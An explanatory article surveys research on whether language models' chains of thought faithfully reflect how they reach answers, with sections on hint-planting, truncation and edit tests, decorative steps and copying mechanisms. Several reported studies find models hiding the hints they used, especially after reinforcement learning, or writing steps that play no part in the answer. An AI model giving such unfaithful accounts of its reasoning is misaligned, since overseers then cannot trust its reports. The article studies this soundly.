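# Do language models reason in their chains of thought or copy tokens? Faithfulness, fine-tuning and the evidence from internal features

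## How a language model produces and learns a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. For example, a model asked "Ana has 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5. How many does she have left?" may reply "19" straight away, or it may first write "4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 5 = 19" and then answer 19. Models that write such steps tend to get more multi-step problems right, and developers now train models to write them by default. The steps also read like an account of how the model reached its answer, but researchers disagree about whether they are. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the process that produced the answer. A model could have produced the same text by reproducing familiar wording, or by copying a number that appeared earlier. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires knowing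 what happens inside a model when it writes, and what its training does and does not score.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model handles text as tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "4 × 6 =", for example, a competent model puts most of its probability on "24". (For simplicity, every number here counts as one token.) To generate text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. The same loop produces the chain of thought and then the answer.

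Nearly all current language models are neural networks called transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025 draft) gives 12 to 96 or more as the usual number of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives, and at the top the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The numbers at a given layer and token position are the model's activations there. By the upper layers, the activations at an equals sign can represent more than the sign itself, such as the number that should follow it. In a lot of later work, researchers look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that they take to stand for something.

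Attention is the part of a layer that moves information from one token position to another. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin use for teaching, the output of attention at position i is a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and all earlier ones:

aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, for all j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, and the weight αᵢⱼ is large when the vectors at i and j are similar. The weights at each position add up to one. A real transformer computes several of these sums in parallel in each layer and learns separately what to compare and what to pass on. In the pencil example, attention at the last equals sign can draw on "24", "−" and "5", and later layers can combine them into 19. But attention can also put almost all its weight on one earlier token and copy it. When the model gives its final answer, "19" is already in the text, so the model can copy it instead of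 computing it again.

### Why written tokens carry results forward

A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of serial computations before it must produce a token. Computations are serial when each needs the result of the one before, as Ana's subtraction needs the 24. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, a theoretical paper from 2024, states that the number of layers limits how many serial computations a model can do without a chain of thought, and that T intermediate tokens raise this limit to T.

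*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) explains that attention carries information only upward, from an earlier position to the higher layers of later positions. Suppose the product 24 first appears in the activations at layer 30 of a 40-layer model. The first 29 layers at later positions have no access to it, and only ten layers remain for the subtraction. If the model writes "24" down, the number enters at the first layer as an ordinary token, and all 40 layers are available for the next step.

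Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a language model producing a chain of thought to a person at a whiteboard whose memory is erased every ten seconds and who may add one word to the board in each interval. Anything the person wants to use later has to go on the board. Real systems store activations from earlier positions to save time, but the comparison still holds because the model could recompute everything in those activations from the tokens. However, the board need not show every calculation, and different calculations can lead to the same word, so a "24" on the board doesn't show how the person arrived at it.

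Experiments support the claim that a model uses the tokens in its chain of thought to compute its answer. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to multiply long numbers. Without a chain of thought, the model began to struggle when both numbers had three digits, but with one it was nearly perfect. Removing all the words from the chains, leaving only numbers and symbols, made little difference. The researchers then replaced a single intermediate number with a random one, and in many cases the later steps changed to match. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, for example, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451. Even in this narrow task, though, the model did not use every step it wrote. When one of the factors was 1, it often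 seemed to copy the other factor whole and ignore the altered digit.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on harder mathematics. They erased each model's finished chain and had the model answer without it. Accuracy on two sets of competition-style problems, MATH-500 and AIME, fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain. They also proved that a transformer without the content of its chain can do no better than the best computation of fixed depth, however it is trained. This result is strong for problems whose length keeps growing, but for a problem as short as Ana's, a fixed number of layers may be enough without the chain. The theorems also don't require the chain to be faithful or even readable.

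Sometimes the text of the intermediate tokens does not matter. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that suitably trained transformers improved on certain problems when they produced a row of meaningless dots in place of a chain of thought. A model can work on the parts of these problems simultaneously, so the extra token positions helped even though the dots recorded no intermediate results.

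### Four ways of getting a chain of thought

Prompting is the simplest of the four routes. It needs no large training set and does not change the model's parameters. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples into the prompt, each with its steps written out, and the models then wrote out steps too. At that time the method improved results only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with ordinary prompts. Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains that had led LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, to correct answers, and found all but two logically and mathematically sound. Sound chains do not show that the model depended on them, so the researchers also tried asking for the chain after the answer. The benefit disappeared,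 which suggests that having the steps first mattered.

Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further to predict the tokens of example texts. These texts can be human traces, which are chains of thought written by people and used as training data. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) paid people to write step-by-step solutions to school math problems and fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on them. A version with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its steps, and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer. The traces also contained special marks that called a calculator, which filled in the results at test time. This complicates the comparison, because the model did not do all the arithmetic in its chains of thought.

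Human traces are expensive, so a stronger model can supply them instead, a method called distillation. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) had a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters write solutions, discarded those with a wrong final answer, and fine-tuned models of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters on the rest. *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022) did much the same with students of 220 million to 11 billion parameters. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the largest student of Ho and colleagues scored 5% with a step-by-step prompt, 15% after training on bare answers, and 33% after training on traces. On a harder set, it scored 6.1% after training on bare answers and 6.8% after training on traces. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer does not guarantee correct steps. If the correct answer were 19, the trace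 "4 × 6 = 26; 26 − 7 = 19" would pass the filter, and the student would be trained on every token of it, including the wrong multiplication.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own chains and answers instead of learning from given traces. A program checks the answers, and training makes the token sequences that ended in correct answers more likely and the others less likely. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, as its example and stresses that this procedure typically rewards the answer and ignores the chain's content. The faulty pencil trace would earn full reward here too. Developers often combine reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek added fine-tuning on curated English chains after a version trained by reinforcement learning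 alone had mixed English with Chinese.

### What the fine-tuning loss scores

Fine-tuning on human traces and distillation use the same measure of error, or loss, as the original training of a language model. For one training example it is

loss = Σ −log p(token | preceding tokens)

The sum is over the tokens the model has to learn, usually those of the trace and the answer, with the question given as context. The term p(token | preceding tokens) is the probability the model assigns to the token that comes next in the example.

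In the pencil trace, the token "24" comes after the question and "4 × 6 =". If the model gives "24" a probability of 0.05, this token contributes −log 0.05 to the loss, or about 3.00 with natural logarithms. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability. If it reaches 0.9, the contribution drops to about 0.11. The model next predicts the semicolon with the correct "24" in front of it, even if it would have written something else, because during fine-tuning the preceding tokens come from the trace.

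The only thing about the model that affects the loss is the probability it gives each token. Two models that both give "24" a probability of 0.9 have the same loss on that token, 0.11, even if one multiplies and the other was merely trained on many copies of the string "4 × 6 = 24". At the final answer, a model can lower the loss either by subtracting 5 from 24 or by copying the "19" at the end of the chain. The loss also weights all tokens equally. In a trace with full sentences, "Ana" and "pencils" count as much as "24", so a model can lower the total a lot by getting the phrasing right.

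### GSM8K

Many of the experiments on these questions use GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school-level word problems in English that Cobbe and colleagues collected, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic and comes with a solution in ordinary language. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) quotes a typical problem in which Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. The solution computes 48/2 = 24 and then 48 + 24 = 72. To check the problems, other workers solved each one again, and Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% contain serious errors.

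GSM8K has long been too easy for leading models. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their fine-tuning results that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of it. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which had trained on a large number of synthetic problems and used a second model to choose among its solutions. GSM8K is still used to compare smaller open models, as in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), and for controlled experiments, where short problems with known steps are an advantage. The usual score checks only whether the final number matches, so a high score, like a low loss, is compatible with quite different ways of producing the answer. When a model writes "4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 5 = 19" and answers 19, what evidence could show whether it worked out the answer by those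 steps or reproduced familiar text and copied a number?

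## What it means for a chain of thought to be faithful

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition in which a faithful chain "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The pencil chain is faithful if the model got 24 by multiplying 4 by 6, got 19 by subtracting 5 from that 24, and based its answer on the result. A chain can meet this standard in some steps and miss it in others, so faithfulness comes in degrees.

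### Four properties that can be mistaken for faithfulness

A chain is plausible if it convinces a reader, but the reader can still misjudge which steps affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a competition geometry problem, in which a model wrote two similar sentences checking its work. The first was about a possible error in the problem setup, and the second, later in the chain, was about a possible error in the coordinates of point A. The first did not change the model's probability of reaching its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

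A chain is correct if its steps are valid. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Schrödinger's CoT* that people can write correct steps that justify an answer but had no part in producing it. Someone who has to show their work for 4 + 7 may remember that the answer is 11 and only then write the steps. A model does the same if it recalls the answer 19 from a familiar word problem and then writes out the multiplication and subtraction.

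Causal use means that the answer depends on the text. A model can use a text that doesn't faithfully show its reasoning, and the extreme case is a text with no content. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave small systems of equations to DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models with no special training for the task. Adding meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. When the researchers replaced the activations at the dots with those from a different problem, the answer changed in about 35% of cases. The models were therefore using the dots, although a reader could not tell from them what the models had computed.

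Finally, a chain is complete if it mentions everything that determined the answer. Suppose the pencil question comes with a note that gives the answer as 19, and the model writes, "The note says 19. Checking: 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 5 = 19, so the note is right." If the model took 19 from the note, the chain is complete because it mentions the note, but it is still unfaithful because the check it describes did not affect the answer.

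### Planting a hint

The most common test checks whether the chain leaves out something that decided the answer. A researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the researcher infers that the hint caused the switch and checks whether the chain mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose chains mention it.

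Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in those tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

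Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of these cases in which the chain acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relation to model size. Chains acknowledged a hint about illicit access to the answer key in 79.4% of cases, but they acknowledged a claim that the model had given the same answer before in only 35.5%.

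These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher words the hint and judges the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues had found 39%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model explain the difference. The judging method alone can change the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% and came seventh of the twelve with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, but scored 98.9% and came first with keyword rules backed by a panel of three other models.

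Researchers also disagree about what a missing hint means. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that when a hint led a model to switch its answer, at least 80% of the chains didn't mention the hint. They argue that many of these chains may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a few sentences cannot report everything in a computation spread over many layers and positions. If so, sampling more chains for the same question should eventually produce one that mentions the hint. With the professor hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains was nearly 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4B but below 50% for the two Llama models. When the hint was a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares, sampling more chains hardly raised the chance of a mention.

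That supports Zaman and Srivastava for one model and one kind of hint. Even there, someone who reads a single chain may not learn what changed the answer, and leaving out the deciding factor is more serious than leaving out a routine step. Their second line of evidence is stronger. They trained models to forget individual steps of a chain and checked whether the answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer, although none of these chains mentioned the hint. A chain that leaves out the hint can therefore still show part of how the model reached its answer.

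Mentioning the hint does not prove that a chain of thought is faithful either. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, 100 everyday moral disputes with and without a cue that suggested the verdict. At least one step clearly changed the probability of the final answer in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% with it. In the other 85%, no step had a clear effect, including any step that mentioned the cue. The hint test would still count a chain as faithful if it contained such a mention.

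### Cutting, altering and replacing the chain

Lanham and colleagues edited the model's chain of thought and checked whether its answer changed. They mainly studied a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on multiple-choice questions from eight tasks. For each question, they sampled 100 chains, which averaged about four sentences.

The truncation test cuts each chain after every sentence, starting with no sentences, and has the model answer from what remains. If the model gives the same answer however early the cut comes, it probably did not need the chain. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. How much the answers depended on the chain had little to do with how much the chain improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil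 service exam, chains improved accuracy by only one percentage point, but the model's answers depended on the chain more often there than on any other task except AQuA.

In the inserted-mistake test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the chain to contain an error, and the tested model continued the chain from there and answered. In one example, the correct calculation was 24% of 30%, or 7.2%, but the altered sentence replaced 24% with 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The tasks ranked in almost the same order as in the truncation test.

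Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked at why tasks differ so much. They inserted mistakes into chains that had led Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, to correct answers. The model then answered wrongly in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on the exam questions of MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. These figures are not quite comparable, because the GSM8K mistakes were altered numbers or operators and the others were misleading statements. Jia and Mu therefore also tested misleading statements on GSM8K, where the model answered wrongly in 6.5% of cases, and numerical mistakes on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard, where it answered wrongly in 64.5%. The difficulty of the task for the model mattered more than the kind of mistake. Jia and Mu call a chain load-bearing when it constrains the answer. They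 distinguish this from faithfulness, which would require comparing the chain with the model's internal computation.

In the filler test, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with dots, trying lengths up to that of the longest chain sampled for the question. The model was no more accurate than with no chain, so the extra token positions alone could not explain the benefit of writing steps. Some newer models do benefit from filler. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems without a chain. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. For such models, some of the benefit of a real chain may come from computation that its words do not describe.

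Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof that a chain is faithful. They also reworded chains to see whether the benefit came from the particular phrasing. They found that on most tasks, larger models depended less on their chains. That fits Jia and Mu's result, since the same question is easier for a more capable model, which can more often answer it without the steps.

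### Measuring single steps

A chain may contain both steps that the model uses and steps that it ignores. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call these true-thinking and decorative steps, and they measure the causal effect of each step with a True-Thinking Score. Let y be the model's answer after the full chain, s the step in question, and s′ the same step with small random changes to its numbers. The researchers stop the chain right after the step, ask for the answer and record the probability of y. They do this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps altered:

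N = P(y | intact earlier steps, s) − P(y | intact earlier steps, s′)

S = P(y | altered earlier steps, s) − P(y | altered earlier steps, s′)

True-Thinking Score = ½ (|N| + |S|)

N measures whether the step is necessary when everything before it is intact, and S measures whether the step can lead the model to y when the earlier steps are altered. In a summary of their work, Zhao and colleagues explain that N alone would miss steps that duplicate earlier ones. Suppose the pencil chain ends with the check "19 + 5 = 24". With the earlier steps intact, altering the check might lower the probability of 19 only from 0.98 to 0.97. With the earlier steps altered, the probability might be 0.60 with the original check and 0.10 with the altered one. N is then 0.01 and S is 0.50, so the score is ½ (0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255.

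Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters and treated a score of 0.005 or less as a sign that a step is decorative. On the MATH competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored this low, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, and some were self-checks.

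The score probably underrates early steps. Because the researchers ask for the answer immediately after each step, a calculation that the model won't need until twenty steps later may barely affect the probability of y. Later steps did score higher on average. But Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lower-scoring half of the steps and had it answer from the rest, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced its accuracy. Many of the low-scoring steps were therefore dispensable, at least once the rest of the chain existed. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as an approximate probe that may miss some causal pathways.

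Du and colleagues measure a step's importance without altering any text. They let the model continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and compare how often it reaches its original answer. They call a step consequential if it changes the probability of that answer by more than 0.1, after allowing for sampling error. When Qwen3-1.7B worked on mathematics problems without its extended thinking mode, only about 2% of its steps were consequential.

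The model may still have used the other 98%, because the measure only identifies the places where the outcome was still open. If a model would write "4 × 6 = 24" every time, the step doesn't change the probability of reaching 19, even though the subtraction needs the 24. Du and colleagues then tested whether other language models could find those places by reading the chain. The best of these judges scored only a ninth of the maximum that the noise in the measurements allowed. Training the judges for the task helped considerably with chains that ended in a wrong answer, but with correct chains they still reached only 10 to 20% of the attainable score.

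### A wrong last line

All tests that alter a chain measure whether the answer depends on the text, which is not evidence of reasoning. Suppose the last line in the pencil example is changed so that the chain reads "4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 5 = 17". A model that answers 17 passes the inserted-mistake test because its answer followed the text, but it could have copied the last number without doing any arithmetic. A model that takes the 24 from the chain, subtracts 5 and answers 19 fails the test, although it used the chain and reasoned correctly from it.

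Copying the last number also doesn't show that the original chain was unfaithful. In the original run, the model may have subtracted 5 from 24 when it first wrote 19, then copied that 19 into its answer. The chain would then be an accurate account of where the number came from. The test with 17 examines only the answer readout, the final stage in which the model turns a finished chain into an answer.

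A more elaborate change can separate the possibilities. Suppose the chain reads "4 × 6 = 26; 26 − 5 = 17", and a note in the prompt gives the answer as 18. The model's answer now depends on where it gets its number:

| | Answer copied | Answer computed |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain used** | The model copies the last number in the chain: 17 | The model takes 26 from the chain and subtracts 5: 21 |
| **Chain unused** | The model copies the number in the note: 18 | The model works out 4 × 6 − 5 from the question: 19 |

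The ordinary inserted-mistake test measures only whether the answer changed, so it does not distinguish 17 from 21. An answer of 19 is also ambiguous, because a model could recall it from a similar problem in its training data. If the model did compute 19 from the question, it may have multiplied and then subtracted within its layers, as the original chain described. The chain would then be accurate even though the model did not use it. Lanham and colleagues allow for this, noting that a chain produced after the answer is settled can still be faithful.

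### Does altering a chain change how the model works?

A model may also detect that 4 × 6 is not 26 and stop relying on the chain. Kang and colleagues, at Brown University, raised this as a general objection to such experiments. They studied three-digit addition in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, using 256 chains in a fixed format. When they altered a number in one step, the next number changed to match only 39.3% of the time on average. Even when they altered the final sum, which the model only had to repeat, it gave the altered sum about half the time and the original sum otherwise.

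The model may ignore its chain less often than it appears to. When the researchers let it continue writing after an alteration, it explicitly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 continuations they labelled by hand. In a few others, it made up a detour to the right result, such as treating 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325.

In a further experiment, the model followed the altered number in one addition step 21.1% of the time. When the researchers forced it to use attention weights recorded from other, unaltered additions, the figure rose to 73.3%. With weights recorded from altered additions it was 14.7%, so replacing the weights was not enough by itself to produce the rise. The alteration had apparently made the model draw less on the number it would normally have used. An answer that stays the same after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the step in the unedited run.

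That last experiment provides part of the reply, since holding the attention weights at their normal values removes much of the distortion. Researchers can also use activation patching, which leaves the text alone and replaces the activations at a step with those from another run. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) did this with chains of lookups among made-up names, arranged so that each replacement should lead to one particular wrong answer. In Qwen3-4B, patching produced the predicted answer for 76.9% of steps, against 11.3% when they patched a random position. Editing the text produced it in 88.2% of cases.

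So text edits gave a higher estimate of dependence than patching here, but they seem to have given too low an estimate in the Brown experiments. This may be because a model can easily detect a wrong sum but has no information about made-up names beyond what the prompt contains. Even when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched the underlying fact in the prompt, only 83% of answers changed as predicted, so patching may account for part of the gap between the two methods. Kang and colleagues also cite evidence that patching can activate pathways that a model does not normally use.

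Resampling, as Du and colleagues do it, avoids the objection because every continuation starts from text that the model wrote, but it cannot detect a necessary step that the model would write every time. The objection matters less for some purposes. Jia and Mu point out that models in practical use often continue from text they did not write, such as the output of a software tool or another model. Users then need to know how a model handles a wrong number in its chain, regardless of what it would have done with the right one.

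## What separates reasoning from copying

Each token in a chain of thought, like the final answer, can come from copying or from reasoning. For example, at least four processes could have produced the 24 in "4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 5 = 19".

### Four routes to the same token

Copying in context means reproducing a token that is already in the prompt or the chain of thought. The second 24 in the pencil chain is probably a copy of the first. The first could also be a copy if 24 appeared in the question, for example as the number of pencils Ana had counted that morning.

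When a model recalls text from training, it produces a token because that token often appeared after or alongside similar text in the training data. "4 × 6 = 24" appears in many multiplication tables, so a model can complete it without representing any boxes or pencils.

A template is a familiar pattern of text with gaps to fill. Many school problems give a number of containers and the number of things in each, and their solutions often start by multiplying the two. A model that has learned this pattern puts 4 and 6 into the gaps and writes 24. It would do the same if Ana had "4 boxes with 6 pencils in total", where multiplying is wrong.

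The model may also apply a rule to the case at hand. In that case, it represents four groups of six pencils and carries out an operation, such as repeated addition (6 + 6 + 6 + 6), that gives the right total for other quantities too.

These processes can jointly produce a single token. For example, a model may follow a template to choose multiplication, then recall the product from memory. Some researchers try to score how much each token depends on memorization.

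### Induction heads

The best understood copying mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. An attention head is one of the weighted sums that a transformer layer computes in parallel. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the induction head makes B more likely to come next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues write this as [A][B] … [A] → [B] in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

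The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Suppose a model has written the pencil chain and begins to check it by writing "4 × 6 =" again. A head in an earlier layer has already added information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of the first 24 includes the information that it follows an equals sign. At the new equals sign, the induction head in a later layer attends mostly to positions with that information and raises the probability of the tokens there. The 19 also follows an equals sign, so the head has to match more than one token to single out the 24, which follows "6 =". The model can then write 24 without multiplying, and if the first line had contained 26, the same mechanism would raise the probability of 26.

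Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by showing a model a sequence of random tokens twice. Recall from training can't help with random tokens, so a head that predicts the repetition must be using the context. Copying therefore differs from memorizing a table, because an induction head follows a general rule that works for any A and B. That rule, however, concerns positions in a text and not pencils.

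Olsson and colleagues found that removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced the benefit of earlier context. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction heads in all eight small open models it covers. Disabling the strongest head in each model clearly impaired copying in three of them, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but works on the same principle.

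New wording in a chain of thought doesn't rule out copying, because models can copy meaning as well as exact text. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found another type of induction head that copies whole words and their meanings instead of single tokens. When they disabled the heads that copy token by token, models paraphrased text instead of repeating it exactly.

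### Three criteria for reasoning

Three working criteria help to distinguish reasoning from copying, templates and recall. The first is that the result should change correctly when the facts change. With 7 boxes instead of 4, the model should write 42 and answer 37, and with "4 boxes with 6 pencils in total" it should answer 1. Copying fails when the copied number is no longer correct, and a template fails when the relation between the numbers changes. Recall can give the right answer for small numbers but should fail for numbers that rarely occur together.

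A model that reasons should also reach the same answer when the problem is reworded. It should still get 19 from "After filling four boxes with six pencils each, Ana gave five pencils to a friend."

The last criterion is that the model should represent the intermediate quantities internally and use them. Some part of the activations should represent 24 and contribute to the answer, 19. If researchers replaced that part with activations that represent 30, the model should answer 25.

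A model can represent the facts of a problem without computing the result. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gives an example from Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, after fine-tuning on arithmetic. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from the model's activations, could recover the last digit of each number in an addition but found almost no trace of the last digit of the sum. Even when a probe finds the result, researchers have to intervene on the activations to learn whether the model uses it.

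### A lookup table and a copied subtotal

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that holds a sensible conversation by lookup alone. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and so on. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

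The machine meets the criterion of changed facts because the programmers have also listed the pencil question with 7 boxes and its answer, 37, and it meets the criterion of surface form because they have listed the rewordings. It would even handle an altered chain, since the list includes conversations in which someone writes "4 × 6 = 26" and asks for the next step. But it does not represent and use the intermediate quantity. It finds the stored 19 by matching sentences and never subtracts 5 from 24, which the programmers did when they wrote the list.

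Block compares this to someone who plays chess against two grandmasters and passes each one's moves on to the other. The play is brilliant, but the skill behind it is the grandmasters'. Likewise, when a model takes a correct answer from a note in the prompt, the skill behind the answer isn't the model's.

Other philosophers dispute Block's conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's use of language, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. The 2015 blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* argues that no memorizing machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed replies.

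The size of the list matters for language models too. If each of the three numbers in the pencil question can take 1,000 values, the question has a billion versions, and training data can contain only a tiny share of them. A model that answers a random selection correctly is therefore not looking up whole answers. Tests with changed facts are much stronger evidence about real models than about Block's machine, but a model could still pass them by using smaller remembered pieces.

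Copying can also be part of reasoning. Suppose a pupil adding up a long list of prices reaches 240 at the end of a page, copies it to the top of the next and continues adding. The pupil still meets all three criteria. A different price on the first page would change the subtotal and the final sum, writing the prices in words would change neither, and the pupil uses the subtotal to reach the final sum. A pupil who copied the final sum from a neighbor would not meet them. The criteria therefore apply to the whole route from question to answer. The second 24 in the pencil chain may be a copied subtotal of this kind. Recall can be part of reasoning too, as when a pupil knows 4 × 6 by heart and works out the rest.

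Language models appear to rely on this kind of copying. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) describes attention heads that fetch information from earlier in the text. Disabling these heads in the open model Mistral-7B made it miss important details in the question, which harmed its reasoning in chains of thought. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) examines how Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B count items in prompts of about 10,000 tokens. With a chain of thought, the models alternate between copying and computing as they retrieve each item and update the count, and then they read off the total.

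### Decoding shift ciphers

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, chose this task because different ways of solving it should produce different errors. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time. The correct answers ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

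A model that applied the rule exactly would score 100% at every shift. If it applied the rule but sometimes miscounted, accuracy would fall as the shift grew towards 13 and then recover, because a shift of 25 backward is the same as a shift of 1 forward. Memorization would produce a peak in accuracy at 13, the shift that internet forums use to hide spoilers. If the model favoured probable text, it would do better when the answer was a common word.

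All three models showed signs of miscounting, memorization and a preference for probable text. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable strings and 26% of the least probable. At a shift of 4, it decoded only 53% and 8%, even though the smaller shift requires less counting.

The final answer often differed from the letters in the chain. For example, after writing S, T, A, Z, GPT-4 might answer STAY, which helps if the Z was a mistake but introduces an error if the correct answer is STAZ. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 made an error in 84 of 100 chains for the most probable strings and in 84 of 100 for the least probable. It still answered correctly after 55 of the faulty chains for probable strings, but after only 19 of those for improbable ones.

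Those 55 answers do not show that GPT-4 could have answered without the chain. When Prabhakar and colleagues had it write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, accuracy dropped to about the level without a chain, which was zero at most shifts. A chain with one wrong letter still contains useful clues, and the model's preference for probable words can correct the error. At a shift of 13, the model may also have memorized how to decode the word directly.

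GPT-4 averaged 32% when Prabhakar and colleagues posed the problem with letters, but was nearly perfect when they posed the same problem with numbers. It could therefore apply the rule, but not reliably in both notations. The researchers call the overall process "probabilistic, memorization-influenced noisy reasoning".

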